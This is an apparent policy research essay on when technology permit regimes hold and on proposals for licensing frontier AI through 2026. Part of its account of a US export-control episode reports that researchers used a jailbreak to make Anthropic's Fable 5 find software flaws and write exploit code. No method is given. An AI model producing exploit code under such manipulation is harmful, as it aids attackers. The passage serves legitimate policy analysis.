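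| Ride-hailing, Germany | Taxi or hire-car licences | Over eleven years; unlicensed drivers only | Using licensed drivers | Ban still in force |
| Genetic health reports, US | FDA authorisation | 23 months for carrier reports, over three years for disease risks | Raw data read by other websites | Partial authorisation from 2015 |
| Bitcoin mining, China | None available after 2021 | About six months' growth in world computing power | Moving or hiding machines | China keeps about an eighth of mining |
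| Offshore exchanges, US and Japan | Registration | Little for customers | Serving them from abroad | Binance's guilty plea in 2023 |
| Exchanges, New York | State licence | Eleven years so far for some exchanges | Leaving the state | About 40 licences; Kraken still absent |
| Bitcoin funds, US | SEC approval | About three years behind Canada | Canadian funds, buying coins | Approval in 2024 |
| Driverless cars, California | State permits | Seven to eight months for paid rides | Tests in Arizona | Licensed service, barred from freeways |
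| Driverless cars, New York | A licensed driver at the wheel | One to two years so far | Using the cars elsewhere | Rule still in force |
| Nuclear reactors, US | Federal licence | Decades, but regulation's share is unknown | None | Quick permits, high costs |
| Genetically modified crops, EU | EU approval and national consent | Over 25 years; most of Europe's fields | Imported feed, research abroad | Looser law agreed for edited plants |
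| Supersonic flight over land, US | None available after 1973 | 52 years; small market | Ocean routes | Repeal ordered in 2025 |
| Edited embryos, most countries | None available | Unknown; no safe product yet | Looking for permissive countries | Bans still in force |

The length of a delay is a poor guide to how strong a rule is. A rule holds if firms in its territory either get permission or stay out. California's permit requirement for driverless cars held although it delayed Waymo by only eight months, while the ban on supersonic flight lasted for decades partly because few airlines wanted to break it.

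Eleven of the sixteen held by that definition. Three failed: American taxi licensing, the FAA's early ban on paid drone flights within sight, and the registration rules that offshore exchanges ignored. Two leaked, because some miners kept working in China and websites kept interpreting 23andMe customers' DNA. Uber's success against the taxi laws is therefore unusual in this group.

### Six ways around a permit

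*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal categories. Companies in these cases used both, and some also got the rule changed or found a way to satisfy it.

The simplest way to avoid a permit requirement is to move somewhere without one. Uber moved its self-driving Volvos from California to Arizona, which required no special permit, as Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. California officials quoted in The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016) said that the permit Uber had refused could have been issued in less than 72 hours. Uber probably objected less to the paperwork than to the idea that the law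 covered it. Fortune (2016) pointed out that Uber might already have planned to test in Arizona.

A company can instead stay abroad and serve customers over the internet, as Binance did. The file-sharing service Kazaa did something similar in the early 2000s. Its founders started it in the Netherlands and, after lawsuits there, sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific state with no copyright law. Pollman notes that legal alternatives such as Apple's iTunes eventually overtook it.

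Genetic testing companies split the product, so that one sold the raw data and others interpreted it.

For a while, Uber got around taxi rules by calling itself a technology company, though judges mostly rejected the label. According to Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, a Philadelphia court ruled in 2015 that the city's taxi rules covered UberX, about a year after the service started there. Uber kept operating, and the rules changed in 2016. Legislators were more willing than judges to accept the label, since most American states created a separate legal category for ride-hailing.

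Uber and Lyft also appealed to a higher level of government, and Texas overrode Austin's rules. This tactic works only if a friendlier authority can overrule the hostile one. Companies facing a national regulator can usually appeal only to the legislature, which may just set deadlines, as Congress did for the FAA.

Amazon grew its drone service through waivers and certificates, and the FAA certified it as an air carrier in 2020. When deliveries began in two small towns in late 2022, each site could send out at most 50 parcels a day in each of four sectors, or about 4,000 a month, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's drone-delivery service rolled out in California and Texas*. This approach keeps the regulator in control, but a company that already has its certificate may feel less urgency about getting a general rule that would admit its rivals.

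Many small drone operators used none of these routes and broke the rule. Adam Thierer, a critic of prior approval, calls the wider pattern "spontaneous private deregulation" in a post listed in *Articles by Adam Thierer*. He means that a law stays on the books while new technology and disobedience make it irrelevant.

### What makes a rule hold?

Whether a permitting regime holds seems to depend on how many things the authority has to check, which may be a few dozen reactor sites or tens of thousands of part-time drivers. A physical chokepoint should help, and rules did hold for reactors, airliners, radio spectrum and maize fields, which all gave authorities something to control. But Bitcoin mines also need buildings and electricity, and Chinese officials closed many of them without stopping the rest. The SEC delayed bitcoin funds without any physical control, because no fund could list on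 an American exchange without its approval.

A company that needs the regulator's home market has more reason to obey, but only if it believes the regulator can shut it out. 23andMe's plans in medicine depended on the FDA, and Waymo wanted to operate in California long term. Kraken could give up New York because it was only one state. But Uber defied American cities even though it badly needed them, and Binance broke the law to keep its American customers.

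Clear legal authority helps too. The FAA's ban on paid flights was weakest while nobody knew whether it was legally binding. But clear authority is not always enough, since miners kept operating in China, whose authority over them was beyond doubt, and Uber carried on in Philadelphia after losing in court. It is not always necessary either. 23andMe obeyed the FDA although no court had ruled on whether its service was a medical device. It may matter more who can enforce the law. Kang argues in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that popularity protects a company only from elected officials, because a competitor with a right to sue can do so however popular the service is. German taxi firms had that right and won, but American courts largely dismissed taxi companies' claims.

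Regulators also do better when they act before a product has many users. Germany stopped UberPop early, while Miami-Dade County in Florida waited. The county required passengers to book hired cars at least an hour ahead and pay more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber had over 10,000 drivers there by the time the commission chairman proposed a bill that Uber said would force it out. After Uber emailed its customers, the chairman withdrew the bill within days, and the commissioners voted ten to two to give preliminary approval to a pro-Uber ordinance.

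But having many users did not always protect a company. Denmark drove Uber out after two years, and 23andMe gave up its health reports with half a million customers. The scooter-rental companies Bird and Lime reached more than 10 million rides within a year of starting, then copied Uber's tactics in Santa Monica, California, and failed. Kang attributes their failure to scooters left on pavements, which annoyed people who did not ride them. He adds that in Austin, where voters also turned Uber down, three-quarters of residents commuted by car. So how often people use a service and how few others it annoys seem to matter more than how many customers it has.

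The absence of a permissive jurisdiction nearby mattered least to whether a rule held. Almost every rule in the table had a permissive neighbour, and most held anyway. Canada had bitcoin funds while the United States did not, and New York bars driverless cars that carry passengers in other states. A neighbour affects where the activity goes, but it affects whether people obey the rule at home only when customers can cross the border easily, as Binance's could online. A permissive country could still weaken the bans on embryo editing if parents were willing to travel.

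Rules tend to tighten after visible accidents. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after a death, and Japan rewrote its law after a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. Scandals can have the same effect. London refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, partly because of Greyball, software Uber had used elsewhere to hide its cars from officials. Pollman describes this as losing a "social licence", the public's tolerance of a business. Uber got a shorter licence than normal the next year after agreeing to share data and accept an independent board for its British business. But Germany's taxi rules, New York's driver requirement and the FCC's control of spectrum all held without an accident. The effect can also fade, since American regulators were dropping cases against cryptocurrency exchanges a little over two years after FTX collapsed.

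No condition correctly separates all sixteen rules into those that held and those that eroded. The closest is a broader version of the chokepoint condition, that an authority can enforce a rule if it has few providers to watch and can reach them. Drone hobbyists, part-time drivers and miners were too numerous to watch, and Binance and the interpretation websites could operate from almost anywhere. Germany is the main exception, because it had thousands of potential Uber drivers but organised competitors watched them in the authority's place.

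### Did innovation move to permissive countries?

Thierer, who worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, popularised the phrase "global innovation arbitrage". In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he predicted that "Innovators can, and increasingly will, move to those countries" with friendlier rules, and ten years is long enough to check this. He gave four examples: drones, driverless cars, genetic tests and the sharing economy. In each, he named Britain as a country ready to welcome businesses that American officials were discouraging.

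He was right about drone testing. Amazon took its tests to Canada (Geier 2015, *The surprising place where Amazon is testing its drones*). At the end of 2022 the more advanced services were still abroad, where drones carried blood in Rwanda and laboratory samples in Zurich (DroneXL 2022). But Amazon opened its first regular American service that December, in California and Texas (Fox Business, *Amazon Prime drones deliver Christmas gifts*), and its big expansion is in the United States.

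Thierer's other examples fit his warning less well. Phoenix, San Francisco and two Chinese cities had paid driverless rides by August 2022, while Britain, in his account, mainly offered a place to test. Technology Liberation Front's *Global Innovation Arbitrage* (2014), a post by Thierer, had warned that companies like 23andMe would look offshore the longer the FDA held out. 23andMe did sell its reports in Britain ten months before it could sell them again at home, but it stayed in California and worked with the agency. The sharing economy went the opposite way from his warning, since nearly every American state legalised ride-hailing while London took away Uber's licence.

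Permits to sell are harder to avoid than permits to test, mostly because a company can test anywhere with a field and a friendly official but has to sell where its customers live. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (Pollman, 2019) gives the example of the scooter company Bird, which did not launch only in cities with favourable laws because that would have limited its growth and its ability to raise money. A company that moves to benefit from one lenient rule may also lose access to investors, skilled workers and a rich market.

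Thierer's claim fits best where the activity does not have to be near its customers, as with China's Bitcoin miners and BASF's plant scientists. He may also be right that a threat to leave is useful even if the company stays. Approvals of commercial drones multiplied in the year after Amazon's warning to the FAA, but the agency had already begun granting exemptions, so the warning can explain only part of the increase.

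His broadest evidence is that eleven of the world's fifteen most valuable internet companies in about 2015 were American and none were European, which he blames largely on Europe's strict data rules. But he also mentions that Europeans attach more stigma to business failure, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It also does not show that companies moved.

### What the delays bought

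The clearest benefits came from the conditions attached to permission, such as Japan's protections for exchange customers and the insurance that American states required for ride-hailing. Regulators could impose both conditions without making companies wait long.

Waiting by itself had smaller benefits. The benefit was greatest for embryo editing, where the only known attempt went wrong and the people at risk were children who could not consent. The supersonic ban spared people on the ground the noise of sonic booms. The three-year wait for bitcoin funds kept some savers out of the 2022 crash, but also out of the recovery.

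Other waits, such as the one for short drone flights, produced almost no identifiable benefit. For longer flights, where collision is a real danger, the extra years have not produced a finished plan. Ryan reports that in 2026 Congress's auditors found gaps in how the FAA was preparing for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Europe's refusal to plant modified crops cannot have kept them out of the food chain, because its livestock ate imported modified soya the whole time.

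Some rules increased the harm they were meant to reduce, or a related one. Germany's closure of working reactors led to more coal burning, and China's mining ban probably raised Bitcoin's emissions. These harms fell on people who had no part in the dispute, so a regulator counting avoided accidents can easily leave them out.

### Is it wrong to start without permission?

Kang, a law professor, thinks companies can serve the public by breaking licensing laws. Taxi rules had protected medallion owners for decades with little public attention, and people could hardly demand a service they had never tried. By launching anyway, Uber let people judge the service and forced officials to reconsider the rules. Kang compares this to how squatters and sit-in protesters exposed bad property laws, though he grants that Uber was rich and acting for profit. Before it launched UberX, Uber itself lobbied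 cities to prosecute Lyft, and its chief executive called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor".

Kang does not assume that the companies will win. New Yorkers who had lived next to Airbnb rentals complained about noise and rising rents, and the city began to enforce strict limits. He sees this as the same process working properly, because the public had learned what the business was like.

Hughes, a business ethicist, starts from what a company expects of other people. Uber needs everyone to respect its bank accounts, leases and shares, all of which exist only because the law defines them. Taxi rules belong to the same system, since they give a licensed taxi owner the right to compete only with other legal taxis. A company that insists on its own legal rights while ignoring its competitors' rights is being unfair. Hughes concludes that a business must obey a rule it dislikes if three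 conditions hold:

- it relies on substantial property rights of its own
- informed people could reasonably defend the rule
- it can seek change through a democratic process, even a flawed one

These conditions leave room for some disobedience. Hughes would not defend segregation laws, and he sees no honest justification for a 2014 French law that made hired cars return to base between bookings. But he thinks reasonable people defend ordinary taxi rules because they worry about traffic, safety and drivers' pay. He argues that if a determined tenth of the population can make a law meaningless by ignoring it, the other nine-tenths lose their say.

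Philadelphia is the hardest case for Hughes. In defending Uber, the business ethicist C. Young argued that the city's taxi regulator was close to the medallion owners and barely answerable to residents. A Republican governor had appointed most of its board, though the city was overwhelmingly Democratic. Young also credited ride-hailing with reducing drunk driving and serving neighbourhoods that taxis neglected. Hughes replies that Uber could have gone to the state legislature, which did change the law in 2016. By 2014, he says, Uber had hired a former senior aide to President Obama, so it could not claim to lack political access. He adds that defiance can backfire. The Dutch ministry refused to discuss new rules with Uber as long as UberPop was breaking the old ones.

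Much depends on whether legislators would have listened to Uber without riders. Wen and colleagues found a link between rider petitions and legalisation, which suggests that the riders mattered and supports Kang. But a company can sometimes win users legally. The FAA ran a pilot programme for drone operations from 2017 to 2020 (FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*), and Cruise gave free driverless rides in San Francisco while its application to charge for them was pending. Regulators who offer no such trial have weaker grounds for complaint when companies start without permission.

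Kang's argument also depends on users being able to judge what they are getting. Passengers soon learn whether a ride is cheap and prompt, but they cannot tell whether its driver is slightly more likely to crash. FTX's customers discovered its problems only after their money was gone. Starting without permission is easiest to defend for products whose faults show up quickly and mainly harm the people who chose them.

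Regulators could remove some of the temptation to defy the rules. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, by Biber, Light and colleagues, proposes that regulators stay neutral by default between established companies and newcomers. For taxis, that might have meant the same insurance and driver checks for everyone and no medallions, which would have left Uber with far fewer rules to defy. *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* warns of the opposite error, arguing that financial regulators who step aside for the sake of innovation may let companies turn their avoidance of the rules into "durable legal permissions". The cryptocurrency industry hopes to get something similar from the Clarity Act.

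### How much can ten cases prove?

Germany's ban on UberPop shows that a popular app doesn't always defeat a licensing requirement, and Amazon's return shows that a country with strict rules doesn't always lose an industry for good. These cases are much weaker evidence for a general rule about when permits hold.

The ten technologies are not a random sample. Most are famous, most of the regulators are American, and Uber accounts for two of the sixteen rows and part of a third. The conditions also overlap. Reactors have a chokepoint, a regulator with clear authority, no personal users to rally and a well-known accident, so we cannot tell from their history which of these mattered. And the idea that a rule holds when providers are few and within regulators' reach came from these sixteen rules, so they cannot also be used to test it.

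A fair test would list every activity that a few countries began to license in a given decade, including dull ones such as tattooing or pawnbroking, instead of starting with famous products. Researchers would record the conditions at the start and only then look up what happened. Rosebrook's survey of every American ride-hailing law did this for one industry.

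## Does any government license frontier AI?

Cities had licensed taxis and the FDA had reviewed medical devices for decades before Uber and 23andMe arrived, but no such regime existed for frontier AI when it appeared. Politicians and AI companies began arguing about one in 2023. As of December 2026, China comes closest to having one, because a company there must pass a government review before it opens an AI service to the public. The United States has no licensing law, but for 18 days in June 2026 it required an export licence for two models, and their developer withdrew both worldwide.

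### Where a permit could go

A government could demand permission at four points in the life of a model.

| Permission needed before | What the authority could judge | Closest example by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned computing power, security, the company's record | None; the EU requires notice of the largest models |
| Use inside the company | The model's abilities, the company's security | None; California requires summaries of the risks |
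| Public release | Abilities, safeguards, intended users | China's filing system |
| Export | Which foreigners would get access | The American order on two models in June 2026 |

A permit required before training can prevent more harm than one required before release, but it rests on weaker evidence. The model does not exist yet, so the regulator has to rely on proxies such as the amount of computing power the company plans to use. Before release, the regulator can use tests of the finished model, but by then thieves could steal the model, and the company's own staff may have been using it for months.

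A government also has to decide whether to license the model or the company. The FDA authorises genetic tests one by one, while New York's BitLicense covers a firm. Licensing each model targets the danger more directly, but developers release new versions every few months and adjust their safeguards in between, so the law would have to define which changes need a new approval. A company licence avoids that problem, but the authority then depends on the company's own procedures to detect unexpected capabilities in new models.

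### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, wanted rules for risky uses of AI and no new agency. The following week, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international inspectorate for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said weaker models should not need licences or audits.

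Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework that September. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to test models before release, manage its data and risks, and report incidents. This was closer to licensing companies than licensing models, since most of the conditions concerned how the developer ran its business.

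Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the fullest argument for regulating frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why these models are hard to regulate after release. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is available, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. They proposed safety standards, mandatory registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, the strongest of which was licensing. They did not call for immediate licensing because they thought it might burden developers out of proportion to the danger posed by the models of 2023. They thought it would make sense only if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale.

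### Capture and measurement

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) compared licensing with disclosure, registration and audits in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* and found practical problems with all four. A licensing authority has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and they doubted that anyone could yet measure safety well enough to base a legal decision on it. They also warned that a licence could protect established companies from new competitors, and the companies calling for licensing in 2023 were the ones best able to pay for it.

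OpenAI's later behaviour only partly fits that suspicion. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to shut out rivals, it would have had reason to keep asking for it. But President Trump had promised to deregulate AI by then, so asking would have gained OpenAI little.

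OpenAI now wants a single federal standard to replace state laws, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic goes further and wants compulsory tests and a government power to block dangerous releases. Google prefers an industry-backed body to check voluntary audits under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models and defend open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

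The senators turned part of their framework into a bill two years later. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer could not deploy an advanced model commercially until the model met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Congress has not passed it or any similar bill.

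The reporting requirement that Anderljung and colleagues proposed was briefly in effect. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with each new model, but the version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

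The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking abilities against a classified threshold. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to those partners, not before public release as many summaries say, so the public could wait longer.

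Under the same section, the order cannot be read to authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could refuse to take part and still release its model under the order alone.

### Eighteen days of export control

Anthropic launched two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group defending computer systems. On 12 June a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everybody. The company described the directive that evening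 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its reasons. If the company's tests are right, the directive did not keep any ability unique to Fable 5 from people abroad.

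Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, for thousands of hours in total. That work did not protect the company three days after launch. A licence normally gives its holder published conditions and a right to a hearing before the authority withdraws it. Waymo knew what it had to prove when California barred it from freeways, whereas the letter Anthropic received gave no details of the concern.

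The episode also supports Guha and colleagues' doubts about measurement. The government and the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging it. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the method is to find.

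The Commerce Department restored a group of American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. So for 18 days two named models were under a true permitting regime, though it applied only to foreigners' access. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving its American customers.

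To secure the return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It agreed to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Lutnick's letter linked the decision to commitments on detecting and dealing with security risks.

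The US government had adopted export licensing for AI models once before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send the parameters of the most powerful closed models to most countries. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it that May, before developers had to comply.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government stopped Anthropic. Altman discussed the launch with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". Officials approved the customers case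 by case, according to the account of Altman's staff memo in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

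That is right as a description of the law, since no statute or rule prevented OpenAI from launching on 26 June. But the company knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and the same administration was making the request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that every frontier release now faces the threat of export controls. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. Its author had predicted an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed the order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a "soft compliance system".

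"De facto licensing" describes the effect on companies better than it describes the law. No rule requires approval before a release, and the government steps in only if it objects. The arrangement resembles enforcement discretion, in that the government holds a strong power in reserve and companies have to guess when it will use it. OpenAI chose to wait, but a company with less to lose from displeasing the government might have gone ahead.

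The US administration has a weak legal basis for requiring a permit to release a model. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully do so without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The administration used export law in Anthropic's case, but that law governs foreign access and gives no general power to approve releases to Americans. If courts treat a model's code or answers as speech, a new licensing law might also have to satisfy the First Amendment. It would then need clear standards, fast decisions and a route to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

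### Rules that only the companies have read

Officials confirmed on 3 August that they had finished the voluntary framework, but they did not publish it or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. 高 reports that it covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, but not open-weight ones. Only the companies at the meeting received the details, and the White House had put no single official in charge.

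Five Democratic senators asked what standards the government was using and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a legal campaign group, sued four government offices for documents, including the legal basis for the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in October by the legal site Lawfare, found it still unclear which models the framework covers, who has read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

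Secrecy makes the capture problem worse than it would be under an ordinary licence. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have seen the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A new company cannot prepare for a test whose threshold is classified. Conner worries more about politics. He argues, though he cites no cases, that without published rules a president could let one party's national committee have a new model before an election and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's release to help a competitor.

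Publishing the hacking benchmark might reveal which attacks the NSA fears, which is a good reason to keep it secret. That reason does not apply to the deadlines, the right of appeal or the list of participants.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which companies should monitor their frontier models and have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. The accord created no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

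### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Before offering the mainland public a chatbot or similar service able to influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is officially a filing, not a licence, but in practice the company cannot open the service to the public until the national regulator accepts the filing. The company first submits its test results to the regulator's provincial office, which also tests the service. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group that opposes American pre-release checks, says the government turned a registration process into a licensing regime and now holds a veto over AI products.

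The tests are mostly about content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. A model that was very good at hacking could pass. The system covers small models as well as the most capable ones, so it licenses public AI services more than frontier AI.

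The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. Those totals include many products from the same companies and exclude applicants that failed or gave up.

The best evidence of delay comes from the first few months. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services, two weeks after the rules took effect. Alibaba presented its own in April and opened it in September. Invited users had access to both in the meantime. The public waited about five months, and the companies spent some of that time improving products they had announced in a hurry after ChatGPT's success. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, but a year later they were still unavailable in mainland China, where the company needed a Chinese partner and official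 approval. Trade tension between the two governments may explain part of that wait.

There is little sign that the system held back the development of Chinese models. The rules exempt research, internal use and services not open to the mainland public, so a company can train a model and publish its parameters for foreigners without filing. Conner lists the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, among the world's frontier developers.

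### Why the European and state laws are not licences

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer does not need the Commission's consent before release.

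American state laws require less. California's, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. In all three states the company decides whether its model is safe enough to release, and officials can punish it for breaking its promises or hiding an incident.

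Congress is considering a law of the same type with a stronger emergency power. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would license the auditors instead of the developers. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers, whose published frameworks would have to cover decisions about internal use as well as release, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). According to BillTrack50, the law would override some state rules, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would give the government a lawful way to do what it did to Anthropic, for Americans as well as foreigners. The bill has gone to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

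Another proposal, which stops just short of a licence, would require developers to submit each frontier model to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the strength of such a rule would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. The deadline would spare developers the kind of wait New York's BitLicense applicants had, but if CAISI were too small to test every model in time, some would be released untested.

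## Would a licence for frontier AI hold?

Governments have already restricted AI chatbots and the chips that AI runs on. These restrictions were not frontier licences, but they show how AI companies and their users respond to government limits.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train the model. OpenAI shut out Italian users, added privacy notices and an age check, and reopened the service on 28 April.

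*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the share publishing a software release (a finished version that other people can download) fell from about 2.4 per cent on a normal day to about 1.2 per cent in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. The paper's finding that output fell by about half refers to these releases. The fall did not appear among other developers, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

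A year later the economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban began with the four after and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced Italians were about a tenth more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced Italians resolved slightly fewer reported problems. In 2023, ChatGPT may have given less experienced users faulty code that they could not correct, or it may have distracted them. GitHub's own AI coding assistant stayed available, so the study measures the loss of one product for a few days.

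Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of the unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' location, rose by about 9 per cent that week. *Beyond Code* (2025), a second study of the ban, found that VPN searches fell back to their old level once ChatGPT returned. Neither study had data on who reached ChatGPT during the ban.

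OpenAI obeyed the authority, but some of its users got around the ban. The ban probably held better in offices than in homes because, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices.

### Products that reached Europe late

EU law did not require companies to get approval before launching a chatbot, but several of them launched in Europe later than elsewhere.

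| Product | First opened to the public | Opened in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Four months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | Ten months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Eighteen months |
| Apple's AI features on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Five months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under three months |

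Google postponed Bard after the Irish privacy regulator complained that the company had not given it enough information. Meta put off its assistant after the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts, and later launched a version with fewer features. Apple held back AI features from iPhones in Europe and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for dominant platforms. That law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so Europeans could use the features on a Mac from October 2024.

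All five products eventually launched in Europe. The gaps probably overstate how much the law delayed them, because companies also stagger launches to add languages and staff, and can easily blame a regulator for the wait. But the list leaves out any product a company quietly decided never to offer in Europe.

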